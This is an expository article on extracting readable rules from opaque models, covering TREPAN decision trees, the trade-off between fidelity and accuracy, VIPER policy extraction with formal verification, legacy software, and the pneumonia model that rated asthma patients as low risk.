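# Learning Explicit Rules from Opaque Models: From Neural Networks to Legacy Software

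## What an opaque model is, and how rules copied from it are judged

An opaque model, or black box, is a model whose outputs people can observe but whose workings they cannot read, either because its owner keeps them secret or because they are too complex. Rule extraction derives explicit rules that reproduce such a model's decisions. In *Rule-Extraction Methods from Feedforward Neural Networks*, El Mekkaoui, Benabbou and Berrado (2023) date the first method to 1988 and review 89 papers on feedforward networks alone.

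For years, a bank's loan officers have read small borrowers' applications, which list income, existing debt and time in the current job, and approved or refused them. This is a decision process, and it can run for decades without being written down. The bank could then use its old files to build a learned model by having a computer adjust a formula until its outputs match the repayment records as closely as possible. The model takes an application and returns "approve" or "refuse". An explicit rule for the same decision might be "If debt payments exceed 40 percent of income and the applicant has held the current job for less than two years, refuse; otherwise approve." A clerk can apply this rule by hand, a computer can execute it without the model, and a refused applicant can challenge it.

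Many learned models are neural networks, which pass their inputs through layers of simple units. Each unit multiplies its inputs by weights, adds the products and passes on a result. Even a tiny network is hard to interpret. *NeuroRule* (Kodavanti, Shahrzad and Miikkulainen, 2026) extracted rules from medical networks with two inner layers of 32 and 16 units. With 20 inputs, a network of that shape has 1,184 weights. Anyone with the file can print them all, but no single weight is a reason for a diagnosis or a refused loan.

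### Rules from interviews and rules from data

Before anyone extracted rules from trained models, programmers got them from people, usually by interviewing specialists. They used the rules in the expert systems of the 1970s and 1980s, programs that applied specialist knowledge, usually stored as rules. One rule in MYCIN, a program for diagnosing infections, was roughly that if the organism came from the blood, is rod-shaped, gives a negative Gram stain, grows without oxygen and entered through the gut, then it is probably a bacteroides, with a certainty of 0.9.

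The chapter *Knowledge Engineering*, in Buchanan and Shortliffe's 1984 book on MYCIN, describes how such rules were developed. The expert told a "knowledge engineer" what to add or change. The engineer edited the rules, reran old cases to see whether anything had broken, and went back to the expert if it had. Then the expert tried new cases until the program failed on one, and the cycle began again. The MYCIN team considered the time this took one of the key problems in building an expert system. It took so long partly because the words an expert uses with a novice are often too loose for a program. The rules also depended on one another more than the team had expected, so an expert writing a new one sometimes had to understand how the program would combine it with the rest.

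Even successful systems took a lot of work to build. Bobrow, Mittal and Stefik (1986), in *Expert Systems*, describe XCON, which the Digital Equipment Corporation used to check and complete customers' computer orders. Expanding it from about 750 rules to about 3,500 took more than 50 person-years. Researchers call this difficulty the knowledge acquisition bottleneck. The textbook chapter *Learning Linear Causal Models* points out that the problem is worse for many tasks because there is no human expert to interview.

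Rules could instead be learned from recorded cases. In 1983, *A Computer-Based Advisory System for Diagnosing Soybean Diseases in Illinois*, by Michalski, Davis and colleagues, compared two sets of rules for diagnosing 17 plant diseases. The team wrote the first set from plant pathologists' own descriptions of how they make a diagnosis. A learning program produced the second from several hundred cases that pathologists had diagnosed. On 340 cases, the learned rules ranked the correct disease first 97.6 percent of the time, compared with 71.8 percent for the stated rules. The stated rules included the correct disease among their suggestions in 96.9 percent of cases, but were worse at ranking it first. The comparison is imperfect because the team weighed evidence differently in the two sets, but the gap is wide. The pathologists' diagnoses contained regularities that their descriptions of diagnosing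 left out.

A trained model can also pick up such regularities, but if it is opaque, people cannot read them, and the bottleneck moves to getting them out of the model. Andrews, Diederich and Tickle (1995) gave this as their motive in *Survey and critique of techniques for extracting rules*, arguing that trained networks might never realise their full potential without some capacity for explanation.

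### Three aims

Suppose someone now proposes to extract rules from the bank's model. It matters a great deal what for.

A regulator may want a description of the model, for instance to check whether it penalises people who have recently changed jobs. The rules must then match the model, mistakes included, because the mistakes are part of what the regulator is looking for. The bank may instead want to replace the model with something its staff can read. In that case, a rule that differs from the model exactly where the model is wrong is an improvement. An economist may want to know whether people who have recently changed jobs really do default more often, and would use the model as evidence. What it is evidence about depends on its training data. If the bank had trained it on the officers' past approvals instead of on repayments, the economist could learn something from it about loan officers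 but rather little about borrowers.

Freiesleben, Molnar and colleagues (2022), in *Scientific Inference With Interpretable Machine Learning*, argue that research on interpreting models often conflates auditing a model with learning about the phenomenon behind it. They imagine a researcher with real data on pupils in Portuguese schools, where grades run from 0 to 20. A simple linear model predicts a pupil's mathematics grade as 10.46 plus 0.77 times the difference between the pupil's Portuguese grade and the average. Each number in the formula describes something about the pupils. For example, 0.77 is the strength of the association between the two grades, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 0.63 to 0.91. The researcher then trains a neural network on all the recorded attributes, which reduces the mean squared error on fresh data from 16.0 to 8.9, but none of the network's weights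 represents anything about pupils.

Freiesleben and colleagues still see a scientific use for the network. They propose to study it as a whole, by measuring how its predictions change with the Portuguese grade across realistic pupils and estimating the uncertainty of the result. This still gives only an association. Even if short job tenure is associated with default in the bank's files, a borrower who stayed in the same job for another year would not necessarily become more likely to repay.

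### Two kinds of access

How people extract rules from a model depends on their access to it. Some can only query it, which means giving it inputs and recording its outputs, while others can also inspect its internals. Andrews and colleagues proposed a classification of extraction methods in 1995 that later surveys largely follow. It has five dimensions: the form of the rules, how much the method uses the network's internals, whether it requires a special kind of network or training, the quality of the rules, and the computation needed to extract them. Most of the field's vocabulary comes from the second dimension. A *pedagogical* method uses only queries. A *decompositional* method derives rules for the individual units inside the network and then chains them together. An *eclectic* method examines the internals but produces rules that relate inputs directly to outputs.

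Duch's *Neural methods of knowledge extraction* summarises two early methods that show the difference. RULENEG queries the model. Given an applicant whom the model refuses, described by yes-or-no features, it reverses one feature at a time and adds that feature to the rule as a condition if the output changes. SUBSET examines the internals, searching each unit for combinations of inputs whose weights together exceed the unit's threshold. If a unit has three yes-or-no inputs with weights 3, 2 and 2 and a threshold of 3.5, no single input is enough but any two are, so the unit is exactly equivalent to the rule "at least two of these three". But a unit with n inputs has 2ⁿ combinations to check, more than a million for 20 inputs, so in practice the search has to stop at some maximum number of conditions.

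Distillation means training a second model on the outputs of a first one instead of on the true answers. It began as a way to save computing power. Bucila, Caruana and Niculescu-Mizil (2006) wanted to run large ensembles, which combine the outputs of many models, on devices as small as hearing aids. They "compressed" each ensemble into a single smaller and faster model, usually with little loss of performance. Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015), in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*, used the name "distillation" and credited Caruana's group with the earlier version. The second model need not be readable, but when it is a set of rules or a decision tree, distillation becomes a form of rule extraction. TREPAN, the subject of the next section, worked this way a decade before the 2006 paper. The simpler model that stands in for the opaque one is called its surrogate.

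Anyone who relies on queries has to choose the inputs, and Kodavanti and colleagues tested one way of doing so without the original training data. They drew each feature's value at random between its lowest and highest recorded values, recorded the network's outputs and fitted rules to those. On ordinary patients, these rules were right 0.7 to 7.5 percentage points less often than rules fitted with the original inputs, depending on the dataset and how much of it the network had trained on. The researchers suggest, plausibly, that random inputs include combinations that hardly occur in life, for which the network never learned sensible outputs, and that the rules reproduced the network's nonsensical outputs. In the bank's case, one such combination would be a 20-year-old with 30 years in the same job. A regulator describing the model may even welcome rules that include these outputs, since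 they are real behaviour, but they contaminate the rules for the economist.

### Fidelity, accuracy and readability

Fidelity is the share of cases in which the surrogate gives the same output as the opaque model, while accuracy is the share in which an output matches the true answer. A surrogate that closely copies an inaccurate model has high fidelity but low accuracy.

Let the bank test its model on 100 old applications whose outcomes it knows. The model is right on 90. A rule extracted from it agrees with the model on 95, so its fidelity is 95 percent. How accurate is the rule? It differs from the model on five applications, and everything depends on which five. If the model was right on all of them, the rule is wrong on all of them, and its accuracy is 90 − 5 = 85 percent. If the model was wrong on all five, then, since there are only two possible outputs, the rule is right on them,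 and its accuracy is 90 + 5 = 95 percent. In general, if *k* of the five fall among the model's errors, the rule is right on 85 + 2*k* applications. The same reasoning gives a bound for any model and surrogate tested on the same cases:

|accuracy of surrogate − accuracy of model| ≤ 1 − fidelity

Similar accuracies do not establish high fidelity. *xDNN(ASP)* (2026), which describes a system for extracting rules from neural networks, reports networks with over 95 percent accuracy and rules with up to 94 percent, and treats similar figures as a sign of high fidelity. Suppose the figures are exactly 95 and 94, so that the network is wrong on 5 cases in 100 and the rules on 6. The two may disagree on only 1 case if their errors overlap as much as possible, and they disagree on 11 if their errors do not overlap at all. Fidelity could therefore be anything from 89 to 99 percent, and finding the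 actual figure requires comparing the outputs case by case.

The *NeuroRule* experiments contain a clearer example. The method improves a population of 100 rule sets over 200 generations of recombination and random change, scoring each rule set by its agreement with the network. This score measures fidelity, though the paper calls it accuracy. The results tables use accuracy in the ordinary sense. In one test on breast cancer data, the network trained only on the middle 80 percent of the samples. It classified 75.9 percent of the remaining samples, which had extreme measurements, correctly, while the extracted rules averaged 90.9 percent. By the bound above, the rules must have disagreed with the network on at least 15 percent of those samples. The rules would clearly be a better classifier for these unusual patients, but they describe the network's behavior on them poorly, and a regulator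 who relied on them would overestimate the network.

A fidelity figure also needs a baseline. If the bank's model approves 90 of 100 applications, the rule "approve everyone" has a fidelity of 90 percent but doesn't describe how the model decides which applications to approve. The figure also covers only the tested cases, so agreement on 95 of 100 old applications is evidence mainly about similar applications. *Checking extracted rules in Neural Networks* (2025) sets a much higher standard, under which an ideal set of rules is correct for every possible input, leaves no input uncovered, is small, and comes from an efficient algorithm.

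Readability, which surveys call comprehensibility, is whether a person can follow the rules. Researchers usually measure it by counting the rules and the conditions in them. Rule sets of very different sizes can be almost equally accurate. When Kodavanti and colleagues rewarded agreement alone, their rule sets averaged between about 39 and 197 conditions. When they also rewarded brevity, the averages fell to between 1.5 and 14. In the most extreme case, on diabetes data, the average fell from 197 conditions to 10, while accuracy fell only from 72.1 to 71.3 percent. For most purposes, that small loss of accuracy is well worth it, because nobody can keep 197 conditions in mind.

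Still, the number of conditions is only a rough measure of how easy rules are to understand. A condition in *NeuroRule* may compare one measurement with another, or raise a measurement to a power, which is harder to understand than "debt above 40 percent of income". Several rules can also apply to the same patient. The program then adds up coefficients for each competing answer and picks the answer with the largest total, so a reader who understands one rule may still not know what the whole set will output.

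### Old software as an opaque object

Now suppose that the bank's decisions come from a program written in 1985 instead of a trained model. This is a legacy system, old software still in use whose authors and documentation are largely gone. In principle, a patient programmer could trace how it handles any application line by line, because every condition is in the source code. In practice, it may be about as opaque as the network, because the conditions that matter to the bank are scattered among thousands of lines that open files and format reports.

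People building expert systems knew this problem well. Bobrow and colleagues noted that an ordinary payroll program contains knowledge of accounting and taxes, but in a form suited to only one use, so anyone who wanted tax advice from it would have to recode it. *Knowledge Engineering* gives a smaller example from DENDRAL, an early chemistry program. Its programmers had built the atomic weight of carbon into a function, and had to edit the function whenever a new element came up.

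Reading the code may not be enough to identify its rules either. *Recognition and Representation of Design Decisions* defines reverse engineering as constructing a higher-level description of a program from a lower-level one, and argues that this requires recognising the decisions behind the code, where a programmer chose one alternative over others. For example, a line that refuses every application from branch 17 is easy to read, but a reader cannot tell from the line alone whether it is a business rule (a condition, limit or calculation that the organisation actually applies) or a workaround for a fault that no longer exists.

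The same measures apply to legacy software, with some adjustment. Someone studying a legacy system can normally both run the program and read its code. Instead of fidelity, the usual requirement is behavioural equivalence, which means that two programs give the same outputs for every input that matters. This is stricter than 95 percent fidelity, because a bank that replaces its loan program, perhaps using a language model to read the old COBOL code, will not accept wrong decisions on one application in twenty. Accuracy is harder to judge, because the old program may have departed from the bank's written policy decades ago, and staff and customers may now depend on the difference.

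## A decision tree built by questioning a neural network: TREPAN

A decision tree arranges rules as a sequence of tests. Each internal node tests the input, and each outcome leads to another node until the path ends at a leaf, which gives the answer. The bank's rule about debt and job tenure would be a tree with two tests. Craven and Shavlik introduced TREPAN in *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks* (1995). The algorithm builds a decision tree from a trained neural network using only queries. Its name stands for "trees parroting networks" and is also the word for a surgical saw used to open the skull.

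Programs that learned trees directly from data already existed, and C4.5 was the best known. They choose each test by how well it separates the recorded cases that reach the node, so they run short of cases as the tree deepens. One of Craven and Shavlik's datasets describes 303 heart patients. After four rounds of even splitting, only about 19 patients would reach each node, too few to choose a test reliably. TREPAN can avoid this shortage because the network can label any number of invented patients.

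### How the tree grows

Craven's 1996 thesis, *Extracting Comprehensible Models from Trained Neural Networks*, gives the fuller version of the algorithm. TREPAN first replaces the true answers in the training cases with the network's outputs, as in any distillation.

TREPAN needs a minimum number of cases at a node before it chooses a test there. The minimum is 1,000 in the original paper and 10,000 in the thesis. If too few training cases reach the node, TREPAN generates more and queries the network for their labels. It draws each feature's value at random, according to how often the values occur in the training data, but every generated case must satisfy all the tests on the path to the node. Because TREPAN draws the features separately, it can combine values that never occur together. To reduce this problem, it re-estimates the frequencies at any node where the cases differ significantly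 from those higher in the tree.

Most tree-learning programs finish one branch before starting the next. TREPAN instead expands the leaf where a new test could remove the most disagreement with the network, which is the leaf *N* with the highest value of

reach(*N*) × (1 − fidelity(*N*))

Reach is the share of all cases that arrive at the leaf, and fidelity is measured only on those cases. The product is therefore the share of all cases that arrive at this leaf and get a different answer from the network's.

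TREPAN does not split a leaf if the network almost certainly gives the same output for every case that reaches it. It keeps splitting other leaves until the tree reaches a size limit set by the user, which is 15 tests in the paper and 31 in the thesis. In the thesis, TREPAN also sets aside a tenth of the training cases and returns the intermediate tree with the highest fidelity on them.

### One split by hand

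Suppose the bank's tree so far tests only whether the loan exceeds a year's income. Smaller loans are 70 percent of applications. Their leaf gives "approve", which matches the network 95 percent of the time, so its score is 0.70 × 0.05 = 0.035. Larger loans are the other 30 percent. Their leaf gives "refuse", which matches the network only half the time, so its score is 0.30 × 0.50 = 0.15. TREPAN expands the leaf for larger loans because its score is higher, even though fewer applications reach it.

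The new test can use three yes-or-no conditions: high debt, short job tenure and a missed payment in the past year. Suppose 800 applications reach the leaf, some old and some generated, with 100 for each of the eight possible combinations of conditions. If the network refuses an application whenever at least two conditions hold, it refuses 400 and approves 400. TREPAN has to find the pattern from these labels.

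TREPAN scores a test by its information gain, the amount by which the test reduces uncertainty about the network's output. If the network refuses a share *p* of a group, the uncertainty in bits is

H(*p*) = −*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂(1 − *p*)

The uncertainty is 1 for an even mixture and 0 for a group with a single output. Testing for high debt alone produces two groups of 400. The network refuses 300 in one and 100 in the other, so each has an uncertainty of 0.81 and the gain is 0.19. The other two conditions give the same gain.

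TREPAN then tries to extend the best single condition into a test of the form "at least *m* of these *n* conditions". At each step it adds a condition and either keeps *m* the same or raises it by one.

| Test | Refused / approved if the test is met | Refused / approved if not | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| High debt | 300 / 100 | 100 / 300 | 0.19 |
| At least 1 of: high debt, short tenure | 400 / 200 | 0 / 200 | 0.31 |
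| At least 2 of: high debt, short tenure | 200 / 0 | 200 / 400 | 0.31 |
| At least 2 of: high debt, short tenure, missed payment | 400 / 0 | 0 / 400 | 1.00 |

Either of the two middle tests leads in a single step to the last one, which reproduces the network perfectly. A tree that checks one condition at a time would need five tests to do the same.

### How well the trees did

The thesis reports results for six classification tasks: recognising stretches of DNA that code for proteins, diagnosing heart disease, assigning stress to letters in English words, recognising promoters (DNA sequences where the reading of a gene begins), diagnosing faults in telephone lines, and predicting the party of members of the US House of Representatives from their votes. For the telephone task, the opaque model was an ensemble of 20 networks. All percentages below were measured on cases kept out of training.

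| Task | Network accuracy | TREPAN accuracy | C4.5 accuracy | TREPAN fidelity | TREPAN tests (conditions in them) | C4.5 tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protein coding | 94.1 | 93.1 | 90.4 | 94.1 | 9.0 (70.5) | 153.3 |
| Heart disease | 84.5 | 83.2 | 74.6 | 96.0 | 10.7 (24.4) | 15.5 |
| Word stress | 87.2 | 83.9 | 80.9 | 91.0 | 26.2 (68.8) | 87.8 |
| Promoters | 90.6 | 87.4 | 85.0 | 89.1 | 11.7 (105.5) | 7.0 |
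| Telephone faults | 65.3 | 63.3 | 60.7 | 89.3 | 9.5 (26.3) | 35.0 |
| Voting | 92.2 | 91.3 | 89.7 | 96.8 | 11.5 (29.7) | 11.2 |

TREPAN's trees were more accurate than C4.5's on all six tasks, and the difference was statistically significant on four, even though C4.5 learned from the true answers and TREPAN only from a network's predictions. Some of this advantage might come from TREPAN's use of tests that combine several conditions, so Craven also ran an improved version of ID2-of-3, a program that learns trees with the same kind of test directly from data. TREPAN was more accurate than this program on five tasks and less accurate on word stress. The networks had probably learned regularities that the tree-learning programs missed, and could then label enough cases for TREPAN to recover them. But Craven chose these tasks because networks outperformed trees on them, so the results don't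 show that learning a tree from a network helps in general.

Craven also removed parts of the algorithm to see what each contributed. Without generated cases, fidelity fell on heart disease, word stress and promoters, but it rose on telephone faults because the measurements on a telephone line depend on one another and the generated cases did not reflect this. Kodavanti and colleagues had a similar problem with random inputs thirty years later. Choosing leaves by reach × (1 − fidelity) made little difference compared with growing the tree level by level.

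TREPAN's search does not guarantee the best tree of a given size. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) points out that solvers for finding optimal trees could be reused with the network's outputs as labels. *Efficiently Transforming Neural Networks into Decision Trees* (2025) converts a network into a tree exactly, whereas TREPAN builds an approximation that is meant to be readable.

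The printed tree for heart disease is much more helpful to a reader than the one for protein coding. It begins by classifying a patient as healthy if at least four of ten signs are present, such as no chest pain during exercise. One of the ten is a fasting blood sugar *above* 120 mg/dl, an odd sign of health that a cardiologist reading the tree could question at once. The protein-coding tree has only two tests, but one requires at least 11 of 13 conditions on three-letter DNA "words", and the other at least 14 of 28. A person could apply these tests by hand without understanding what they mean.

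### Zhou's dilemma

Craven and Shavlik reported both fidelity and accuracy. Andrews and colleagues recommended judging extracted rules by both, along with comprehensibility and consistency (whether rules from different training sessions give the same answers). Zhou (2004), in *Rule Extraction*, objected that rules sometimes cannot have both high fidelity and high accuracy. When the network gets a case wrong, the rules can either reproduce its answer, which lowers their accuracy, or give the true answer, which lowers their fidelity.

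The argument is correct, but the conflict is narrower than the word "dilemma" suggests. On the heart data, TREPAN's trees and the networks disagreed on about 12 of the 303 patients, and the trees were right about 4 fewer patients overall. The networks must therefore have been right on about 8 of the 12 and the trees on about 4. If the trees had copied the networks perfectly, they would have lost those 4 correct diagnoses and gained the other 8, so higher fidelity would have raised accuracy. Fidelity and accuracy seriously conflict when someone wants rules that are better than the network.

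More usefully, Zhou argues that researchers had confused two goals. One, which he calls rule extraction *for* neural networks, is the regulator's goal of understanding how a particular network behaves. For this purpose the rules must have high fidelity to the network, and their accuracy doesn't matter. Rules that outperform the network are even undesirable, because they can't show how it works.

In rule extraction *using* neural networks, the network is only a means to what the bank wants, an accurate and readable replacement. Zhou would therefore drop fidelity from the criteria. The bank needs to test the extracted rules against true outcomes and compare them with rules of the same kind learned directly from the data, because going through a network can make the rules less accurate. In *Faithful to What?*, Eshbaugh (2025) trained a network to predict medical insurance costs and fitted a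 linear formula to its outputs. On a scale where 1 is a perfect fit, the formula scored 0.92 against the network but only 0.67 against the true costs. A linear formula fitted directly to the true costs scored 0.78. This is only one dataset, but the result is the opposite of what Craven found with trees, and a fidelity score alone would not have revealed it.

### Copying a controller

Craven also applied TREPAN to a network that other researchers had trained to run lifts in a simulated ten-storey building. A tree with only four tests agreed with the network on whether to stop or continue in about 90 percent of situations. Most disagreements came where the network rated the two actions about equally, so they hardly mattered. In other control tasks a single disagreement can be disastrous, but fidelity gives equal weight to harmless and disastrous disagreements.

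*Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction* (Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama, 2018) gives an extreme example. A corridor has a large prize down a side turning near its left end and a slightly smaller prize at its right end. The teacher, which is the policy (a rule for choosing an action in each state) to be copied, walks left and takes the turning. A policy that always goes left matches the teacher everywhere except at the turning, but it walks past the turning and gets nothing. One that always goes right collects the slightly smaller prize, even though it differs from the teacher almost everywhere.

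A copied policy can also drift, because its actions determine which states it reaches next. One mistake may take it to a state the teacher never visited, where it has no examples to follow. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) gives the standard bound. If the copy errs with probability ε at each step of a task lasting *H* steps, and each step is worth up to one point, it can lose on the order of ε*H*² points. For an error rate of 1 percent over 50 steps, that is 0.01 × 50² = 25 points out of 50. Roughly, this is because the chance of making any mistake is at most 0.5, and one mistake can lose all 50 points.

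DAGGER, an algorithm from *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (2010), tackles drift by letting the copy act and recording the states it reaches. The algorithm then queries the teacher for the right action in each state, adds these examples to the training data, trains a new copy and repeats. In tasks where one wrong action loses everything, though, the worst-case loss still grows with the square of the number of steps.

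VIPER, the algorithm of Bastani and colleagues, adds a weight for how much is at stake in each state *s*:

weight(*s*) = V(*s*) − min over actions *a* of Q(*s*, *a*)

V(*s*) is the total reward expected if the teacher takes over from *s*, and Q(*s*, *a*) is the reward expected if the teacher takes over after action *a*. The weight is the reward lost by taking the worst action. Suppose that in the video game Pong, the worst move loses 0.1 points while the ball is far away and 1 point when it is about to pass the paddle. VIPER then draws the second state ten times as often for the next tree's training data. After a fixed number of rounds, it returns the tree that performed best. Bastani and colleagues prove a better bound than DAGGER's for this kind of weighting, but the proof doesn't cover decision trees, so VIPER is a heuristic for them.

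| Task | Nodes in the tree | Tree's score | Network's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | 769 | 21.0 | 21.0 |
| Simplified Pong, with a wall for an opponent | 31 | 250 | 250 |
| Cart-pole (balancing a pole on a moving cart) | 3 | 200 | 200 |
| Half-cheetah (a simulated running robot) | 9,757 | 4,014 | 4,189 |

The first three scores are the maximum possible. These counts include leaves, so the cart-pole tree has one test and the Pong tree has 384. The Pong tree used seven measurements, such as the ball's position and speed, rather than the screen image. DAGGER needed 7,967 nodes to reach the same score, so the weighting made the tree much smaller.

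### Proofs about the extracted trees

Bastani and colleagues wanted trees mainly because software can prove properties of them. In simplified Pong, the ball's motion and the tree's choices both follow linear formulas within each region of possible states. They could therefore write one long logical formula stating that a ball that starts in the upper half of the screen returns there within 40 steps, assuming the ball has a minimum vertical speed. If this always holds, the ball keeps returning, so the player never loses. They then used Z3, an automated solver, to search for a counterexample.

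It found that the paddle could oscillate and miss when the ball started near the edge of the screen, although the tree had played perfectly in 50 test games. Adding a test at the top of the tree that chose a safer action in that region fixed the problem, as did making the paddle slightly longer. With either repair, Z3 proved in under 5 seconds that the tree never loses, which no number of test games could have established.

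The other proofs were more limited. For cart-pole, the researchers used Z3 to prove that the pole stays up for the first ten steps, under a linear approximation of the physics. For full Pong, they had no equations for the game, so they chose five states and computed how far the measurements could change in each before the tree's action changed. This took less than 3 seconds per state. Reluplex, a tool for verifying neural networks, took between 12 and 649 seconds on a comparable network at four of the states and timed out after an hour on the fifth.

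All these proofs apply only to the tree. The original network did not fail on the counterexample found in simplified Pong, but Bastani and colleagues had no way of knowing whether it would fail on another. An operator who wants the guarantee has to run the tree in place of the network, which is Zhou's second goal.

Farooq and Iqbal (2026), in *Formal Verification of Learned Multi-Agent Communication Policies via Decision Tree Distillation*, tried to use results verified on decision trees to draw conclusions about the original network. They copied policies for five simulated drones into trees with 97.9 percent fidelity. Using a model checker, a program that works through a system's possible states, they calculated a 0.3 percent chance of a collision under the trees. In the worst case, the network's chance is higher by the number of steps times the rate of disagreement, or 200 × 0.021 = 4.2.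 This bound is useless because a probability can't exceed 1. They therefore simulated the network, and collisions occurred in 0.2 percent of runs. This is reassuring, but the same sort of evidence had missed the flaw in simplified Pong.

A tree that a solver can check may still be far too large for a person to read. Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues (2024) argue in *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* that VIPER has this problem, because a reader can look up the conditions behind a single action but can't work through a deep tree in their head. The drone trees had about 1,800 tests each.

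Pruning can sometimes shorten a tree while keeping most of its reward. Ringer and Tokic (2026), in *Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning*, copied networks for ten control tasks into trees of up to 1,024 leaves, then removed branches and measured the reward again after each cut. On a task of landing a spacecraft, one tree shrank from 1,024 leaves to 32 while its average reward fell from 237 to 206, though rewards varied widely between runs. The trees did much worse on running robots, where even before pruning they earned only 56 percent of the network's reward on half-cheetah and 46 percent on a two-legged walker. VIPER's half-cheetah tree had earned 96 percent of its own teacher's reward, but it had nearly 5,000 leaves. There may be no tree for such a controller that both performs well and is short enough to read.

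## The pneumonia model that rated asthma patients as low risk

In the mid-1990s, researchers in Pittsburgh and their colleagues were comparing ways to predict which pneumonia patients would die. They wanted to help doctors decide whom to admit to hospital and whom to send home with antibiotics. Home treatment costs far less, and it spares low-risk patients the infections that spread in hospitals. The researchers found that one model rated asthma patients as low risk, a more dangerous oddity than the blood-sugar condition in TREPAN's heart-disease tree.

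### Eight models and 14,199 patients

In *An evaluation of machine-learning methods for predicting pneumonia mortality* (1997), Cooper, Aliferis and colleagues used the records of 14,199 adults with pneumonia in 78 American hospitals, about 11 percent of whom died in hospital. Clinical experts chose 46 features, including age, asthma, blood pressure and X-ray findings. The team trained eight models on 9,847 patients and tested them on the other 4,352. The models included a neural network with about 600 weights, a rule learner, and logistic regression, a standard statistical method that converts a weighted sum of the features into a probability.

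A doctor using such a model mainly needs to know how many of the patients it rates as safe will die. The team therefore counted deaths among the 10 percent of patients each model rated safest, then the safest 20 percent, and so on up to 60 percent. For every model, fewer than 1.5 percent of the safest 30 percent died. At every cutoff, the death rates for the eight models were within one percentage point of each other. The team calculated that showing a reliable difference between logistic regression and another model would take about 450,000 patients on average.

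*The Use of Misclassification Costs To Learn Rule-based Decision Support Models* (Ambrosino, Buchanan and colleagues, 1995) describes the rule learner. One of its rules rated patients as low risk if they were under 23 and their blood oxygen was above a certain level. The researchers could set how much worse it was to rate a dying patient as low risk than to rate a survivor as high risk. When both errors counted equally, the rules were right about 89.9 percent of the test patients, but only by rating almost everyone as low risk. When the first error counted 30 times as much, accuracy fell to 44.6 percent, but the model was far more useful for admissions. It rated only 1,521 patients as low risk, and 15 of those died.

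Later accounts of the project give the network a much bigger lead, usually an AUC of 0.86 against 0.77 for logistic regression. AUC is the probability that a model gives a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient who died than to one who survived. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1. But these figures come from a second dataset of 2,287 patients, some of whom had been treated at home. Cooper, Abraham and colleagues (2005), in *Predicting dire outcomes of patients with community acquired pneumonia*, used this dataset to predict severe complications and some intensive-care admissions as well as deaths. Their best model averaged ten networks, trained with methods that Caruana, Baluja and Mitchell (1995) had developed for pneumonia in *Using the Future to "Sort Out" the Present*.

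The network scored 0.863 on this dataset, but a set of 35 rules scored 0.851, and the difference was not statistically significant. Logistic regression scored 0.828 when trained on 1,200 patients but only 0.774 when trained on 1,601. The drop may have come from how the researchers selected its features. The network was the most accurate model, but its lead over the readable models was probably much smaller than the gap between 0.86 and 0.77.

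### The asthma rule

The best-known account of what happened next is Caruana, Lou and colleagues (2015), in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*. Caruana had worked on the original comparison. On one of the datasets, the rule learner had produced this rule:

HasAsthma(x) ⇒ LowerRisk(x)

Pneumonia patients with a history of asthma were less likely to die than pneumonia patients in general. Doctors know that asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous, so they usually sent these patients straight to intensive care. According to Caruana and colleagues, this care lowered the patients' risk of death below average. In his talk *Interactive Machine Learning via Transparent Modeling* (2017), Caruana added that people with asthma tend to seek help sooner.

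These explanations are plausible, but the published comparisons did not test them. The hospital records could also show this pattern if doctors admitted people with asthma even when their pneumonia was mild, because the asthma patients in the data would then have been less ill to begin with. Either way, a hospital that used the rule to decide whom to send home would endanger people with asthma.

The researchers assumed that the neural network had learned the same pattern. They could have tried to repair it by removing the asthma feature, retraining without asthma patients, or relabelling those patients as having died. They rejected the network because they couldn't know what else needed repair. Pregnant women, for example, might also receive especially intensive care, so the network might have learned that pregnancy lowers the risk. The researchers chose logistic regression for use on patients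 instead. It had learned the asthma pattern too, but they could find the negative weight and change it to zero or a positive number.

*A Prediction Rule to Identify Low-Risk Patients with Community-Acquired Pneumonia* (Fine, Auble and colleagues, 1997) used the records of the same 14,199 patients to derive a readable rule that doctors can use to sort patients into five classes.

### A model made of curves

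Logistic regression is easy to read because each feature has a single weight, but this also limits it. If age has one weight, every extra year must raise the risk score by the same amount. A generalised additive model replaces the weight with a curve, so the score can stay flat until 50 and then climb. Caruana and colleagues used an extended version called GA2M, which adds a few surfaces for pairs of features:

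g(E[y]) = β₀ + Σ fⱼ(xⱼ) + Σ fᵢⱼ(xᵢ, xⱼ)

Here *y* is 1 if the patient dies and 0 otherwise, so E[*y*] is the probability of death, *p*. The function *g* converts *p* into log-odds, log(*p* / (1 − *p*)). The constant β₀ sets the baseline risk, each *f*ⱼ is the curve for one feature, and each *f*ᵢⱼ is the surface for a pair of features, which a reader can view as a heat map.

The program fits the single-feature curves first, building each from many small decision trees. It then looks for pairs of features that explain the remaining errors. The 46 features form 1,035 possible pairs, and the pneumonia model uses ten of these pairs, for a total of 56 terms. The term for age and cancer represents a pattern that two separate curves could not. Among patients with cancer, the youngest have the highest risk, while among the others risk rises with age.

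The 2015 tests used the same split of the 14,199 patients as the 1997 comparison. They also included a much larger task, predicting which patients would return to hospital within 30 days of leaving. The two opaque models, random forests and LogitBoost, each combine many decision trees.

| Model | AUC, pneumonia deaths | AUC, return to hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.843 | 0.752 |
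| Random forest | 0.846 | 0.767 |
| LogitBoost | 0.849 | 0.784 |
| Additive model, curves only | 0.854 | 0.780 |
| GA2M | 0.858 | 0.783 |

GA2M slightly outperformed both opaque models on pneumonia and almost matched the better one on the second task. The table doesn't include a neural network, but Caruana and colleagues put the old network about 0.02 above logistic regression on the pneumonia data. That would give the network a score of roughly 0.86, about the same as GA2M. With results this close, a hospital would do better to train a readable model from the start than to extract rules from an opaque one.

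The model for the larger task was harder to read because it had more than 4,000 terms. That is too many curves for anyone to study, so the researchers listed the terms that contributed most to each patient's score. A doctor can use this list to check an individual prediction, but could miss a dangerous pattern that affects other patients.

### Reading and editing the asthma term

To read a prediction, a doctor adds up the terms. A baseline risk of 10 percent corresponds to a score of −2.20. In the pneumonia model, being 86 years old adds 0.35, and a temperature above 41.5°C adds about 1. If every other term is zero, the total is −0.85, and the predicted risk is

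1 / (1 + e^0.85) = 0.30, or 30 percent

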